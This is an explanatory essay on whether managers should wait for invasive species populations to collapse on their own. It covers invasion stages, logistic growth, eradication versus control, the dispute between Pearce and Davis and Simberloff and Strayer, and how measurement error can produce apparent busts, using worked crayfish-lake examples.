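# Should managers wait for invasive populations to decline on their own?

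## What are managers choosing between when an invader arrives?

People carry plants, animals and microbes to new regions, some on purpose (crops, pets, garden plants, game fish) and others by accident, in ballast water, packing timber or the mud on a boot. Most of these species never establish a lasting population, and only some of those that do cause harm. An invasive population is one that spreads and does harm in a region where people have introduced its species. Conservation agencies, water companies, farmers and park wardens then have to decide whether to try to reduce or eradicate it, contain it or leave it alone. Some people favor leaving it alone, because some invasive populations have grown very large and then collapsed although nobody acted against them. To judge whether managers can plan on such a collapse, we need to know how invasions progress and what else managers could do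 about them.

### From arrival to harm

Botanists used to describe an invasion as a series of barriers, while zoologists described it as a series of stages. *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions*, by Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, combined the two. Its stages are transport, introduction, establishment and spread. IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, lists the same stages in its glossary entry *invasion stages*.

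A species first has to cross a geographical barrier, usually with human help. It may then be kept in captivity or cultivation, where most house plants stay permanently. Many insects, fungi and ballast-water animals skip this stage because people unknowingly release them straight into the environment. Once outside, individuals have to survive and reproduce, and the population has to sustain itself for several generations. If births don't replace deaths, it dies out even if some of its members breed. A population that persists then has to disperse and establish itself again at each new place, usually in conditions that differ a little more from those where it first arrived.

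Most introductions fail somewhere along this path, but a species that fails once may still succeed later. Blackburn and colleagues cite starlings in New York and pines in the South African fynbos (a shrubland) as examples. The odds of success also vary by group. Simberloff's 2010 textbook chapter, *Invasive species*, reports that about half of the freshwater fish, mammal and bird species that people moved between Europe and North America established populations, and more than half of those became invasive.

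Invasive species cause harm in many ways. The descendants of a few North American beavers released in Tierra del Fuego in 1946 numbered more than 50,000 by 2010 and have turned large areas of southern beech forest into meadow. The brown tree snake reached Guam in cargo after the Second World War and eliminated nine of the island's twelve native forest bird species. Zebra mussels settle on native mussels in such numbers that the natives suffocate or starve.

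### Why the numbers follow an S

A few founders in a habitat with plenty of food, and often without the predators and diseases of their old home, multiply slowly at first in absolute terms, then very fast, then hardly at all. The usual formula for this S-shaped path is the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the number of individuals, r the growth rate of an uncrowded population and K the number that the habitat can support. While N is much smaller than K, the bracketed term is close to 1 and the population grows by a nearly constant percentage each year. As N approaches K, the term shrinks towards zero and growth stops. Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues, in *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions*, suggest using the logistic curve as the expected path of a new invader and as a baseline for identifying a later collapse.

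Suppose, for example, that someone releases 50 foreign crayfish into a lake that can support 100,000 of them, and that r is 0.9 a year. The lake holds about 120 crayfish after one year, 4,300 after five and 99,700 after fifteen. The population grows fastest in the ninth year, when it gains about 22,000 animals. After five years it is still only 4 per cent of its eventual size, and someone walking the shore might see nothing wrong.

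Real invasions often start more slowly than the equation implies, so a decade without visible harm is weak evidence that a population is harmless. Brazilian pepper stood in Florida as isolated trees from the mid-nineteenth century and began to spread rapidly only around 1940, after drainage and flood-control works had changed the water table. In *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins*, Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2026) describe a brown alga, *Rugulopteryx okamurae*, that lived in a French lagoon for thirteen years with no visible effect. After it reached the Strait of Gibraltar in 2015, it spread fast and came to dominate reefs.

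### Removing, confining or thinning a population

Simberloff thinks keeping a species out is by far the best course. Once a species is established, managers who want to act can choose among three aims. Eradication means removing every individual from a defined area. Containment means keeping the population within its present area, and control means continually reducing its numbers or the harm it does, but neither involves removing the whole population.

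The right choice depends mostly on how far the population has spread. Haubrock and colleagues classify established populations by whether spread is still limited and whether harm is visible. They argue that eradication is most feasible while spread is limited, and that it may be worth doing even before any harm shows, since removal now can be cheaper than decades of control. Where a population has visibly spread, they expect managers to resort to containment and control.

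Eradication requires removing every animal, and Simberloff notes that finding and removing the last few may cost more than removing most of the population did. He gives four conditions for success: enough money to finish the job, an authority that can compel cooperation, a known weak point in the species' life cycle, and a reasonable chance that the species will not soon return. Most of these conditions become harder to meet as a population spreads. It crosses more property lines, so a single landowner who refuses access can undo the work, and there are more neighbouring colonies from which the species can return.

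Crayfish are hard to eradicate. They burrow, so searchers miss them, and traps catch some sizes better than others and tend to leave behind the animals that avoid traps. As numbers fall, the survivors become harder to catch and do better because they have fewer rivals. Japanese knotweed is also hard to eradicate, because its rhizomes (creeping root-like stems) can run more than two metres deep, and a piece weighing a few grams can regrow. For both, Haubrock and colleagues find that success has been largely confined to small, isolated sites, such as a pond or a knotweed patch spotted early.

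Early discovery can depend on luck. A diver who had read about the damage the alga *Caulerpa taxifolia* was doing in the Mediterranean recognised it in California, probably within a year of its arrival, and a four-year effort eradicated it. Agencies have occasionally eradicated widespread populations too, which Simberloff takes as a sign that conservation could be more ambitious. But those eradications required extensive and expensive campaigns, often with farming or public health at stake.

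Control, by contrast, has to continue indefinitely. Biological control, in which managers release a natural enemy of the invader, is a partial exception. Only a minority of these projects work, but those that do can suppress a pest cheaply and permanently. Results also vary by place. Two South American weevil species subdued water hyacinth on Lake Victoria but had minimal effect on it in Florida.

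### Boom and bust

All of this effort would be wasted on a population that was about to collapse anyway. A bust is a large, rapid and lasting fall in a population after a period of rapid growth, and the growth is the boom. Strayer and colleagues divide a solitary boom-bust, meaning one rise and fall without recovery, into four phases:

1. Before the boom, the species is absent, or present in low numbers during a lag.
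2. In the boom, numbers climb rapidly.
3. In the bust, they fall rapidly.
4. After the bust, the population persists well below its peak or dies out.

Smooth cordgrass in the Yangtze estuary roughly followed this course, expanding for about five years and then declining as its own beds trapped sediment and the tide covered them for less and less of the day.

In a recurrent boom-bust, the population rises and falls repeatedly, at regular or irregular intervals, and sometimes with smaller peaks each time. The distinction matters to managers because, in short records, the low point of a recurrent boom-bust looks just like the end of a solitary one. Simberloff and Gibbons (2004), in *Now you See Them, Now you don't!*, suspected that several widely cited collapses were temporary lows of this kind. They added that a population on a small island or other restricted site may never recover from its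 low.

Strayer and colleagues call their own definition of a bust "frustratingly vague" and do not set a minimum size for the fall in population. Busts happen at different speeds in forest trees and water fleas, and a fall of 20 per cent can matter greatly in one place and not at all in another. They instead ask each study to state its own threshold. Simberloff and Gibbons had counted only falls believed to be of at least 90 per cent in under thirty years. Other researchers have counted smaller falls. Of 29 published studies that gave figures, nine reported falls of 50 to 74 per cent. Any claim that busts are common or rare therefore depends partly on the threshold chosen.

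It also matters what is declining. Researchers have described declines in an invader's range and effects as well as its numbers, and these don't always change together. In the Hudson River, the effect of zebra mussels on zooplankton (tiny drifting animals) rose and then fell, but it was not correlated with mussel density, probably because the mussels' body sizes had changed.

Poison, harvesting and imported natural enemies have caused many invasive populations to crash. Only a spontaneous decline, meaning one that deliberate human control did not cause, is evidence of what happens when managers do not intervene.

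### Two ways of holding back

Do-nothing means taking no action because managers expect the population to decline. Wait-and-see means delaying action while monitoring the population, with the option of acting later. The two can look identical, since no one is setting traps in either case, but they need quite different arguments to justify them.

Doing nothing relies on a forecast that the population will bust, that it will do so before it causes lasting damage, and that it will stay down. Strayer and colleagues point out that a bust usually can't be demonstrated until several years after it has happened, so a manager who relies on one may not know for a long time whether doing nothing has worked.

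Waiting can be justified even if the invasive population never declines on its own. *When is a "wait and see" approach to invasive species justified?* (Sims and Finnoff, 2013) treats waiting as a way to learn how damaging the invasion will be. Economists use the term "option value" for the gain from delaying a costly, irreversible step until more is known. *Bioeconomics of invasive species* (Sims, Finnoff and Shogren, 2016) weighs this gain against the pressure to act quickly. A manager who waits will regret the delay if the damage turns out worse than expected. But if the damage turns out mild, a manager who has already committed the budget will regret not having the money for a worse invader.

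In the model that Sims and colleagues use, damage grows with the invader's range, fluctuating randomly, and stays at its maximum once the invader has filled the available area. Even so, delay can be the better choice when the species spreads slowly and predictably, like the Japanese beetle, and the response is irreversible, like releasing a biological control agent. For a species that spreads fast and erratically, such as the cereal leaf beetle, acting at once is better in the model.

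In practice, waiting can turn into doing nothing. A manager may wait partly because she hopes the population will collapse on its own, which is reasonable if she has a plan in case it doesn't. If she has stopped counting the population and spent the reserve on something else, she is doing nothing, even if the plan on file calls it something else.

### The five choices in the invented lake

Suppose the crayfish occupy one bay in year one, half the shore in year five and the whole lake in year fifteen. Each column shows what a manager making the choice in that year would face, except that the wait-and-see and do-nothing rows follow one manager from the start. The removal figures come from the logistic equation above.

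| Choice | Year 1 (about 120 crayfish) | Year 5 (about 4,300) | Year 15 (about 99,700) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eradication | Crews trap one bay, then search for survivors over several seasons | Crews work half the shore, with a much longer search and a real risk of missing some | Trapping has little hope; draining or poisoning the lake would kill native animals too |
| Containment | Wardens screen the outlet and check boats and bait buckets | The same work, with more crayfish pressing on the outlet | Still worthwhile if nearby lakes are clean, but with no end date |
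| Control | Trappers remove about 110 a year to hold the number steady | Trappers remove about 3,700 a year to hold it steady | Trappers first halve the population, then remove about 22,500 a year to keep it there |
| Wait-and-see | The manager surveys yearly, sets 1,000 crayfish as the point for action and keeps money in reserve | The survey at the end of year four found about 1,800, so trapping has begun | If the trapping worked, few or no crayfish; if not, containment and control remain |
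| Do-nothing | No survey and no reserve | No survey, and little visible damage | Either a bust has come, or the manager has a full lake and the choices in the column above |

The table makes wait-and-see look better than it is in one respect, because the manager in it always knows the true count. A real survey could easily miss 120 crayfish in a lake. The result of waiting therefore depends heavily on the detection probability, the chance that a survey finds a population that is present. If poor surveys keep the manager from noticing the crayfish until there are 10,000, she starts removing them less than three years later than she planned but has ten times as many to catch.

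## Who argues for leaving invaders alone, and who objects?

Most of the people who argue for leaving invaders alone write for the general public, and they seldom set out their reasoning in steps. Put together from their books and articles, it runs roughly like this:

1. Many invasive populations decline without anyone acting against them.
2. As a population declines, the harm it does fades too.
3. Control is costly, and it can do harm of its own.
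4. Managers should therefore often leave invaders alone.

Few writers rely equally on all of these premises. Some care mainly about the money, and at least one would leave most invaders alone even if they never declined. Evidence against a premise therefore matters only to the writers who rely on it.

### Four advocates of restraint

In his book *Invasion Biology* (2009), quoted by Strayer and colleagues, Mark Davis, a biologist at Macalester College in Minnesota, called a fall in abundance after a period of dominance a "common dynamic". His practical advice seems to rest more on cost than on expected declines. *Alien Invasion?*, a profile of him in Scientific American, reports his view that agencies waste resources on supposed invasives that they could better spend on protecting habitat. He also disputes the familiar claim that invasive species endanger more species than anything except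 habitat destruction. In an article for Macalester, Greg Breining writes that Davis sees little point in ripping out buckthorn (a shrub) or throwing Asian carp on the bank to die. Leaving buckthorn alone could be right even if it never declined, provided the money saved went to protecting habitat.

Ken Thompson, an ecologist at the University of Sheffield, wrote *Where Do Camels Belong?* (2014). Science News, in *‘Where Do Camels Belong?’ explores invasive species*, reports that he examined the accusations against non-native species and found that most of these species don't deserve their bad press. According to Open Road Media's page for the book, camels evolved in North America and lived there for tens of millions of years, while the leek, a national symbol of Wales, came to Britain with the Romans. Such examples make it harder to say where a species belongs, but they give no reason to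 expect an invader to decline. However, Strayer and colleagues list Thompson's book among the popular works that often assert some version of boom and bust.

Fred Pearce, an environmental journalist, goes furthest. In the introduction to *The New Wild* (2015), which Beacon Press released as an extract titled *Nature in a World of Humans*, he writes that introduced species usually "swiftly die out or settle down and become model eco-citizens". He says they rarely eliminate natives and usually leave a place with more species than before. He also thinks efforts to keep introduced species out may often weaken nature, because these species are good at colonising land that people have damaged. According to Penguin Random House's description of the book, he also questions published estimates of what invaders cost.

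The Economist's *Boom and bust* (2011) was much more cautious. It reported a New Zealand survey that found Argentine ants had vanished from many of the places where people had recorded them. The government had estimated that controlling the ants might cost NZ$68m a year, then about US$53m. The Economist wrote that the treasury would save a good deal of money if the ants declined on their own, but it did not advise the government to cancel any control measures.

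### A strong claim and a modest one

Pearce claims that introduced species usually settle down, and a manager who accepts this could reasonably do nothing by default. The Economist's report supports only a weaker claim, that some invasive populations collapse. It is therefore worth surveying a population before spending a lot of money, though the survey may find that the ants are still there.

The strong claim is also about the wrong group of species for a manager's purposes. Pearce is talking about the tens of thousands of species that people have introduced, while a manager is usually dealing with one of the minority that became invasive. Suppose people introduce 1,000 species, 900 die out or stay harmless, and 5 of the remaining 100 later collapse. Then 905 of the 1,000 have died out or settled down, as Pearce says, but a manager facing one of the 100 has only a 5 per cent chance of seeing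 it collapse. These numbers are invented, and the real share of invasive species that collapse could be much higher, but it can't be worked out from Pearce's claim.

Ecologists disagree even about how many introductions are harmless. Under an old rule of thumb, the "tens rule", 1 per cent become pests. Simberloff, Bortolus and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic and persistent bias against invasion science*, say that many invasion scientists regard this as far too low, and they cite a rough estimate of 50 per cent for vertebrates. Estimates have risen partly because researchers now look for less visible harm, such as changes to the soil caused by nitrogen-fixing plants, and partly because some populations, like Florida's Brazilian pepper, spread rapidly only after a long lag. A species that seems to have stabilised may therefore be doing damage that nobody has measured. But Simberloff and colleagues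 concede that nobody has assessed most non-native species. Researchers probably study the troublesome ones first, so the rest may be less harmful.

The public seems to favor the strong claim. Strayer and colleagues cite a Dutch survey by Verbrugge and co-authors (2013), in which an overwhelming majority believed that nature tends to return to its original state after an invasion. They also quote a 2016 Detroit Free Press article about salmon in the Great Lakes, which attributed to experts the view that "any introduced species" tends to boom, then decline and level off. The survey is evidence of what people expect, not of what invaders do, and it doesn't show that the same people would oppose trapping or poisoning. But a landowner who expects the lake to recover anyway has less reason to let a trapping crew cross her land.

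Strayer and colleagues suggest that the idea may appeal to people because it fits an older belief in a balance of nature. Pearce, however, rejects that belief. He says that fewer and fewer ecologists think of nature as stable, and that fire, flood and disease constantly remake it. If he is right, there is no natural equilibrium to reduce an invader's numbers, and anyone who expects a particular population to decline needs a specific reason, such as a disease or a shortage of food. This does not weaken Pearce's main argument much, since he wants people to welcome most foreign species whether or not they decline.

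### Where the two sides disagree about facts

Researchers disagree about how often invasive populations collapse. In a 1996 book, Mark Williamson gave several examples, mostly from islands, but called collapses "not common". Simberloff and Gibbons concluded in 2004 that spontaneous crashes were a minor phenomenon, although they complained about the lack of reliable long-term data. Davis disagreed in 2009, as did the ecologist Julie Lockwood and her co-authors, who wrote in a 2013 textbook that boom and bust "may be quite common". In 2016 Lockwood and Kevin Aagaard reported collapses in many populations of introduced birds.

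People who think collapses are common don't always argue for restraint. Lockwood thinks they are common, but she also signed the 2024 paper by Simberloff and colleagues, which defends treating every invasion as potentially harmful. These positions are compatible because collapses could be common even if nobody can predict which populations will collapse, or how much damage they will do first. Knowing how often collapses happen would therefore not settle the argument, although a very low figure would weaken the case for restraint more than a high one would strengthen it.

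The claim that harm fades with the population can also be tested, and objectors have good counterexamples. Strayer and colleagues point out that some effects lag behind the invader's numbers and that others are irreversible. Sometimes a second invader causes the first one's collapse, so counting only the first would wrongly suggest a recovery. Zebra mussels often crash a few years after the related quagga mussel arrives, because the quagga mussel usually outcompetes them. In much of the Great Lakes, this replacement vastly increased the combined number of the two mussels and their effects on the rest of the ecosystem. In Iceland, the foreign Nootka lupine enriches the soil with nitrogen, and cow parsley, also foreign, may then replace it.

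These cases show that harm doesn't always fade, but they don't show how often it does. The Economist described a case in which it may have faded, since native ants seemed to be returning to the places that Argentine ants had left.

People disagree about whether control usually works well enough to justify its cost. In *Protecting What Matters: Stories of Success* (2018), the US Department of the Interior argues that the belief that control is hopelessly difficult and expensive has weakened political will and let small problems grow into big ones. It responds with examples of successful control. These can show that control is possible, but not how often it fails, because the collection leaves out failures.

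A dispute in 2024 had a similar weakness on the other side. Pereyra and co-authors argued in the journal BioScience that invasion research is biased against introduced species, and noted that some eradication programmes have had bad results. Simberloff and colleagues reply that the paper cites one example of this, and that many more programmes have had strikingly good results, including saving native species from extinction. One of the two reviews they cite covers mammals on islands. Their case is strong there, but Pearce accepts that foreign predators have caused mayhem on small, remote islands, so this evidence does little to show that he is wrong about a river in Ohio.

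### Where they disagree about values

Better counts would not resolve everything, because "harm" appears in two of the premises and people mean different things by it. Suppose a lake gains six foreign species and loses one native mussel that lives in few other places, leaving it with five more species than before. Pearce, who thinks that species come and go and that change is the normal state of nature, could see this as nature at work. A conservationist who wants the mussel to survive will see a loss, and further surveys of the lake will not show that either of them is mistaken.

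Pearce argues that if change is the norm, there is no harm in the changes that foreign species cause. This doesn't follow, because a normal change can still be unwelcome. Floods are normal, for example, and people still build levees. Kirkus Reviews, in an otherwise fairly friendly review of the book, asks how Pearce can admit that foreign species can cause us "inconvenience" and still conclude that we should let nature run wild.

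Pearce partly answers this by allowing exceptions. He says people may reasonably try to halt the spread of zebra mussels in American waterways, rats on oceanic islands or rabbits in Australia, and may protect the species and habitats they love, as long as they admit they are doing it for themselves and not for nature. This covers much of what managers do. Pearce would not object to a water company clearing mussels from its intake pipes, for example, because the company does not claim to be acting for nature. He mainly objects to conservationists who remove species because they are foreign.

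Some defenders of mainstream invasion biology would say that this describes very few people. Pereyra and co-authors defined the bias as the view that "all introduced species are regarded as invasive". Simberloff and colleagues answer that their field has never held this view and has long treated invasive species as a subset of introduced ones. To find the bias, Pereyra and co-authors read the introductions of 300 papers on the ecological effects of non-native species. They classed 66 per cent as framing the species only as a conservation problem, 33 per cent as neutral and 1 per cent as presenting an opportunity. Simberloff and colleagues object that introductions exist partly to explain why a subject matters, so one would expect them to dwell on damage. That seems fair, since a doctor can open a paper on tumours with the number of deaths without being biased. Still, a field that mostly studies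 damage will mostly find damage, which weakens another figure that Simberloff and colleagues cite, from an IPBES report, that 85 per cent of the documented impacts of non-native species were negative. The figure covers only impacts that somebody chose to document, and the share among all impacts could be quite different.

The two groups also disagree about killing animals. Pereyra and co-authors called people who eradicate sentient invaders callous and cruel. Simberloff and colleagues reply that this criticism ignores the native animals the invaders harm. Both sides care about suffering or survival but differ over whose should count for more. Someone who objects to poisoning rats on moral grounds has a reason to leave them alone whether or not their numbers will fall.

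*Open Border Ecological Markets*, a philosophy paper that criticises Pearce and others, calls the socio-economic arguments for letting species move freely largely normative, and says this is why they appear mostly in popular books. This fairly describes Pearce's call to welcome foreign species. It is less fair to Davis, whose claim about declines could be disproved by long-term counts.

### What the objectors conclude about doing nothing

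Simberloff and Gibbons reject the possibility of a collapse as a reason for doing nothing, except for the few species that people have repeatedly seen collapse. Their abstract names two widespread species that seem to follow this pattern, the giant African snail and Canadian pondweed. They warn that even these species may do lasting ecological damage before they crash. A manager with pondweed in her lake therefore has some reason to expect a decline, but she still has to consider the damage it could do first.

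Strayer and his 17 co-authors call it "particularly unwise" to do nothing on the assumption that troublesome species will soon go away on their own. They object to planning on a decline that nobody has any specific reason to expect, although people sometimes cite them as rejecting restraint in general. Their judgment depends on the present state of knowledge, with few long-term studies and little understanding of why particular populations fall. They accept that some invaders do boom and bust, and that doing nothing may be the right response to some booms, depending on the cause. Their objection mostly doesn't apply to the modest claim, since a government that surveys its ants before paying to kill them is not assuming that they have gone.

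In 2024, Simberloff and colleagues acknowledged gaps in what ecologists know, but reported a consensus that these gaps do not justify inaction. They also criticised Davis for arguing in 2011, with co-authors, that managers should wait to act until they notice harm.

Simberloff and colleagues argue against waiting by comparing new populations to actinic keratoses, rough patches of skin that occasionally turn into cancer. By one estimate, about 0.6 per cent of them become cancerous each year, and more than half are thought to disappear on their own. Most dermatologists still advise treating them at once, despite the risk of pain and scarring, because the cancer can kill.

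This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a high rate of spontaneous decline is enough to justify waiting. Even if most populations disappeared on their own, it could still be right to remove them all if removal were cheap and the few that stayed did great damage. But a doctor can usually treat a keratosis quickly and cheaply, and only some invasions are as quick and cheap to remove. The comparison fits a single clump of knotweed found in its first summer fairly well, but not knotweed along forty miles of riverbank, where the money spent trying to remove it might have protected a great deal of habitat elsewhere.

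## Can a manager tell in advance that a population will collapse?

A manager who is thinking of leaving an invasive population alone needs to know how often populations like hers collapse, and whether she can measure anything now that would predict a collapse in hers. Researchers disagree about how often collapses happen, and a recent attempt to predict which populations would rise and fall did only slightly better than guessing.

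### Two counts that disagree

Simberloff and Gibbons considered spontaneous crashes a minor phenomenon. They thought disease might explain the repeated collapses of the giant African snail, but they had no explanation for those of Canadian pondweed. They attributed several other apparent crashes to cycles or to competitors that people introduced later.

Even the snail's decline is hard to plan for. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) writes in its invasive species database that the snail's populations often crash over 20 to 60 years. It cautions against crediting these crashes to the rosy wolfsnail, a predatory snail that agencies released to control the pest. A farmer with giant snails in her crops can therefore reasonably expect a decline, but it may take decades.

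The evidence that collapses may be common comes from Aagaard and Lockwood's study of 68 introduced bird populations in Hawaii, Puerto Rico, Los Angeles and Miami. According to Strayer and colleagues, Aagaard and Lockwood defined a collapse as a fall of 90 per cent within ten years of the peak. Their data came from the Christmas Bird Count, in which volunteers spend one day recording every bird they find in a circle fifteen miles across. Of the 68 populations, 44 had declined at some point for reasons other than hunting or control, 24 had lost at least 90 per cent within ten years, and 16, nearly a quarter of the total, had then stayed that low for at least three years.

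Simberloff and Gibbons probably found fewer collapses than Aagaard and Lockwood mainly because the two studies selected populations differently. Simberloff and Gibbons worked from collapses that somebody had noticed and reported, while Aagaard and Lockwood took every introduced bird at their sites with a suitable record, including birds whose disappearance few people would have noticed. For example, they counted the yellow-faced grassquit in Hawaii as a collapse, though its peak was only 0.06 birds per hour of searching, or about one bird every seventeen hours. They also counted some falls that Simberloff and Gibbons might have called temporary, since four of the sixteen populations later recovered. The thresholds don't explain the disagreement, because Simberloff and Gibbons allowed a longer period, thirty years, for the same fall and so should have found more collapses.

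Even an abundant population can collapse. The common myna in Hawaii collapsed after reaching 135 birds an hour, the highest peak of any population in the study.

Both findings could be right, because introduced populations may collapse fairly often while lasting, unaided collapses of serious pests remain rare. But neither finding measures how often populations collapse once they have become invasive, which is what a manager wants to know. The high rate among birds may also have little to do with invasion, since three of twelve declining native populations in Hawaii met the same definition of a collapse.

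An overall rate of collapse would not tell a manager which populations will collapse. In the bird data, neither location nor taxonomic order explained much about how severe or rapid the declines were, although there were few sites to compare. Strayer and colleagues suspect that small, isolated places such as islands and lakes are more prone to busts, because food runs out sooner and crowded animals can't leave. The bird data loosely fit this idea, as 14 of 34 island populations collapsed, compared with 2 of 10 on the mainland. A species' record elsewhere may also help predict a collapse. Seven of the bird species lived at more than one site, and five of those collapsed either everywhere or nowhere. Both patterns could be due to chance, because there were so few species.

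Published reports of busts don't help much in predicting a collapse. Strayer and colleagues reviewed 56 papers on boom and bust in non-native populations. The papers can't show how common busts are, because researchers tend to write about populations that have fallen. Only 16 demonstrated a cause for the decline, while 35 suggested one without demonstrating it and five gave none. Many of the studies were also short. Of the 54 with a stated length, 22 ran for ten years or less, and only 11 for more than forty.

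### Busts that exist only in the counts

Some reported busts may never have happened. Ecologists usually measure a bust by comparing the highest count with a later low count. Strayer and colleagues tested this method on simulated populations whose history they knew.

They generated a population that grew along the logistic curve and then, from year 10, fell by a chosen amount. In the standard case it fell by half, and in one case it didn't fall at all. They added random error to each year's count, usually with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 30 per cent of the mean. Then they smoothed the counts by averaging over three years, measured the fall from the peak and compared it with the true fall. They repeated this with more and less error, shorter and longer records, and other ways of measuring the fall.

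The method often found busts in populations that had simply grown and levelled off. A small example makes it clear why. Suppose a lake holds exactly 1,000 crayfish every year, and a manager's estimates have a standard deviation of about 25 per cent:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 940 | 1,210 | 870 | 1,050 | 1,480 | 990 | 1,130 | 720 | 560 | 1,040 |

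The highest estimate is 1,480, in year 5, and the lowest after it is 560, in year 9. The manager would report a fall of 62 per cent in four years, although the population never changed. The apparent fall would be 36 per cent if she used three-year averages, and 40 per cent if she compared the peak with the average of all later years.

The problem is that the manager chose the peak because it was high. The highest count on record is usually due partly to luck, and that luck doesn't carry over to later counts.

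Chance rarely produces a fall of 90 per cent unless the counts are very poor, so Simberloff and Gibbons avoided most of this error by using that threshold. Smaller falls are more doubtful, and nearly a third of the published studies that gave figures reported falls about the size of the false bust in the table. Aagaard and Lockwood also measured from the peak, but they allowed for error by simulating a range of possible values for every count. By this method, most of their sixteen collapses were almost certain, but they included the red-whiskered bulbul in Hawaii even though they put the probability that it had collapsed at only about 15 per cent.

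Strayer and colleagues had better results with a test that doesn't depend on the peak. It checks whether a run of counts differs from the earlier ones by more than chance would explain. The test rarely indicated a bust in a population that had not fallen. It worked best on long records with little error, which few managers have.

### Why populations fall, and what gives warning

A manager who knew why her population was likely to fall could say more about when it would happen and whether it would last.

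Researchers most often attribute collapses to natural enemies. Enemies that an invader left behind may arrive later, or local ones may become better at attacking it. Strayer and colleagues think such a collapse is likely to last. They suggest predicting it by fencing predators out of small plots and repeating the experiment over several years. If the gap in survival between animals inside and outside the fences keeps widening, predators are killing a growing share of the population.

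Some invaders use up or spoil what they live on. If this happens quickly, the population never booms, but if it happens slowly, the population can grow large before it suffers. Earthworms invading the forests of northeastern North America may boom and then bust as they eat the accumulated leaf litter. Declines like this are probably the easiest to foresee, because a warden can measure the depth of the litter every autumn. They usually happen once, and numbers should stay low until the resource recovers. But foreseeing the decline does little to help a warden protect the forest floor, since the worms decline only after they have eaten the litter.

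A population can also overshoot. If crowding takes time to reduce births, numbers keep growing past what the habitat can support and then fall. The simplest model of this puts a delay, T, into the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(t)(1 − N(t − T)/K)

The outcome depends on r multiplied by T. Below about 0.37, the population levels off smoothly. Between 0.37 and 1.57, it swings above and below K by less each time, and above 1.57 the swings continue indefinitely. The invented crayfish lake had an r of 0.9 a year, so a delay of two years gives 1.8. The crayfish would then rise and fall about every eight years, with roughly twelve times as many at the peak as at the low point. Someone who studied the lake for ten years could report a bust of more than 90 per cent, but the crayfish would soon recover. A decline of this kind lasts only if the population dies out at its low point. Managers can get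 some warning of such swings from the growth rate and the age at which the animals breed, and would get more from a long record of the same species elsewhere.

Low genetic diversity is harder to use as a warning sign of collapse. Many invasions start from a few individuals, and some species that reproduce without mating can start one from a single individual. Such a population may flourish until it meets a disease or a spell of extreme weather that few of its members can survive. Researchers in Australia believed that low diversity had contributed to the decline of an invasive European blackberry. A laboratory can measure genetic diversity fairly easily, but some invaders with very little of it, such as Japanese knotweed in Britain, have done extremely well. Measuring diversity also doesn't show when a population will collapse, because nobody knows when a disease will arrive. A decline may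 not last if some resistant plants survive or people bring in new stock.

A later invader can displace an earlier one, as quagga mussels do to zebra mussels. Some ecologists think species that spread quickly tend to be weaker competitors. If they are right, the first invaders to reach a busy waterway may often be replaced by slower-spreading, stronger competitors. A manager may get several years' warning of such a decline by checking whether a likely competitor already lives in connected waters. The first invader's decline may well last, but the newcomer can do as much harm or more.

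Researchers have documented human control as the cause of a bust in a larger share of cases than any other mechanism. A bust caused by trapping ends when the trapping stops, and it isn't evidence that the population would have fallen on its own. A manager who hears that the species she manages has collapsed in the next valley should find out whether anyone was trapping it there before she decides not to trap. A population may also fall for natural reasons during a control campaign, and managers may then wrongly credit the campaign. *Projecting future damage costs of non‐native species* (2026) lists boom-bust swings among the factors that make the effectiveness of control hard to project.

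Native species rise and fall for many of the same reasons. Plants that thrive on disturbed ground fade as other vegetation grows back, and a changing climate can make a site unsuitable. Strayer and colleagues warn that a decline caused by changes in the surrounding vegetation may be only local or temporary. The same plant may be booming on a newly cleared site a mile away. They also expect most invaders to face several of these pressures at once. A manager therefore can't work out the cause just by watching a population rise and fall, and without knowing the cause can't say whether the decline will last.

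### The Hudson River mussels

Even good evidence that an invader's death rate is rising can mislead managers into predicting a collapse. Zebra mussels multiplied rapidly in the Hudson River in late 1992. Over the first twenty years of the invasion, the share of mussels that died each year rose from 46 per cent to more than 99 per cent, partly because blue crabs, a native predator, were eating more of them. But according to Strayer and colleagues, the number of mussels in the river did not change in response, because enough young ones settled each year to replace the dead.

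If 46 of every 100 mussels in a river die in a year, 46 young ones must replace them to keep the population steady. If 99 die, 99 are needed. Annual survival has then fallen from 54 per cent to 1 per cent, but the number of replacements needed has only a little more than doubled. Mussels produce many more young than ever settle, so replacing the extra deaths may not be hard. A manager who wants to forecast a decline therefore has to measure births as well as deaths.

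The evidence that the bivalve's numbers held steady is fairly strong. *Long-term changes in a population of an invasive bivalve and its effects* (Strayer, Cid and Malcom, 2010) describes random sampling within separate zones of the river. The work covered twenty years, so one unusual count is unlikely to have misled the researchers.

Some of the harm eased anyway. Strayer, Malcom and Cid (2009), in *Recovery(?) of native bivalves following the zebra mussel invasion*, report that populations of the river's native mussels and clams fell by 65 to 100 per cent between 1993 and 1999. In 2000 the declines stopped or reversed, and one native mussel more than doubled its density over the following years. People who favor restraint care more about damage than about numbers, so this is better news for them than a bust would have been. But nobody had predicted it from the mussel counts, and it surprised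 the researchers.

In a commentary on the river's recovery, Strayer asked readers to imagine how they would react if a factory had caused such changes for twenty years. He also listed invaders that have not subsided after decades or centuries, including chestnut blight, Dutch elm disease and carp. He concluded that some invasions may ease fairly quickly, while others may have severe effects for centuries or longer.

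### What forty years of bird counts could predict

Strayer and colleagues said the field most needed long records, and a few have appeared since. Oro and Tirabassi (2026), in *Stochastic colonization, transient and boom–bust dynamics shape invasions by native taxa*, analysed forty years of counts of 47 native waterbird species in 53 wetlands in eastern Spain. Hunting, drainage and pollution had nearly emptied the wetlands of birds, which returned once the authorities introduced protection. Oro and Tirabassi argue that birds settling in an almost empty wetland behave much like invaders, at least within that wetland, although they may face more of their natural enemies than a foreign species would.

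They applied the kind of test that had done well in the simulations to 102 records of the more common birds and found boom and bust in 77 per cent of them. This definition was broad, requiring only that a bird's average numbers rise to a peak and then fall by any amount. Only 13 of the 102 records met a stricter definition, which required the population to start below ten breeding pairs, climb above fifty and end at less than half its peak. Whether boom and bust was the usual outcome or fairly unusual in these birds therefore depended on the definition.

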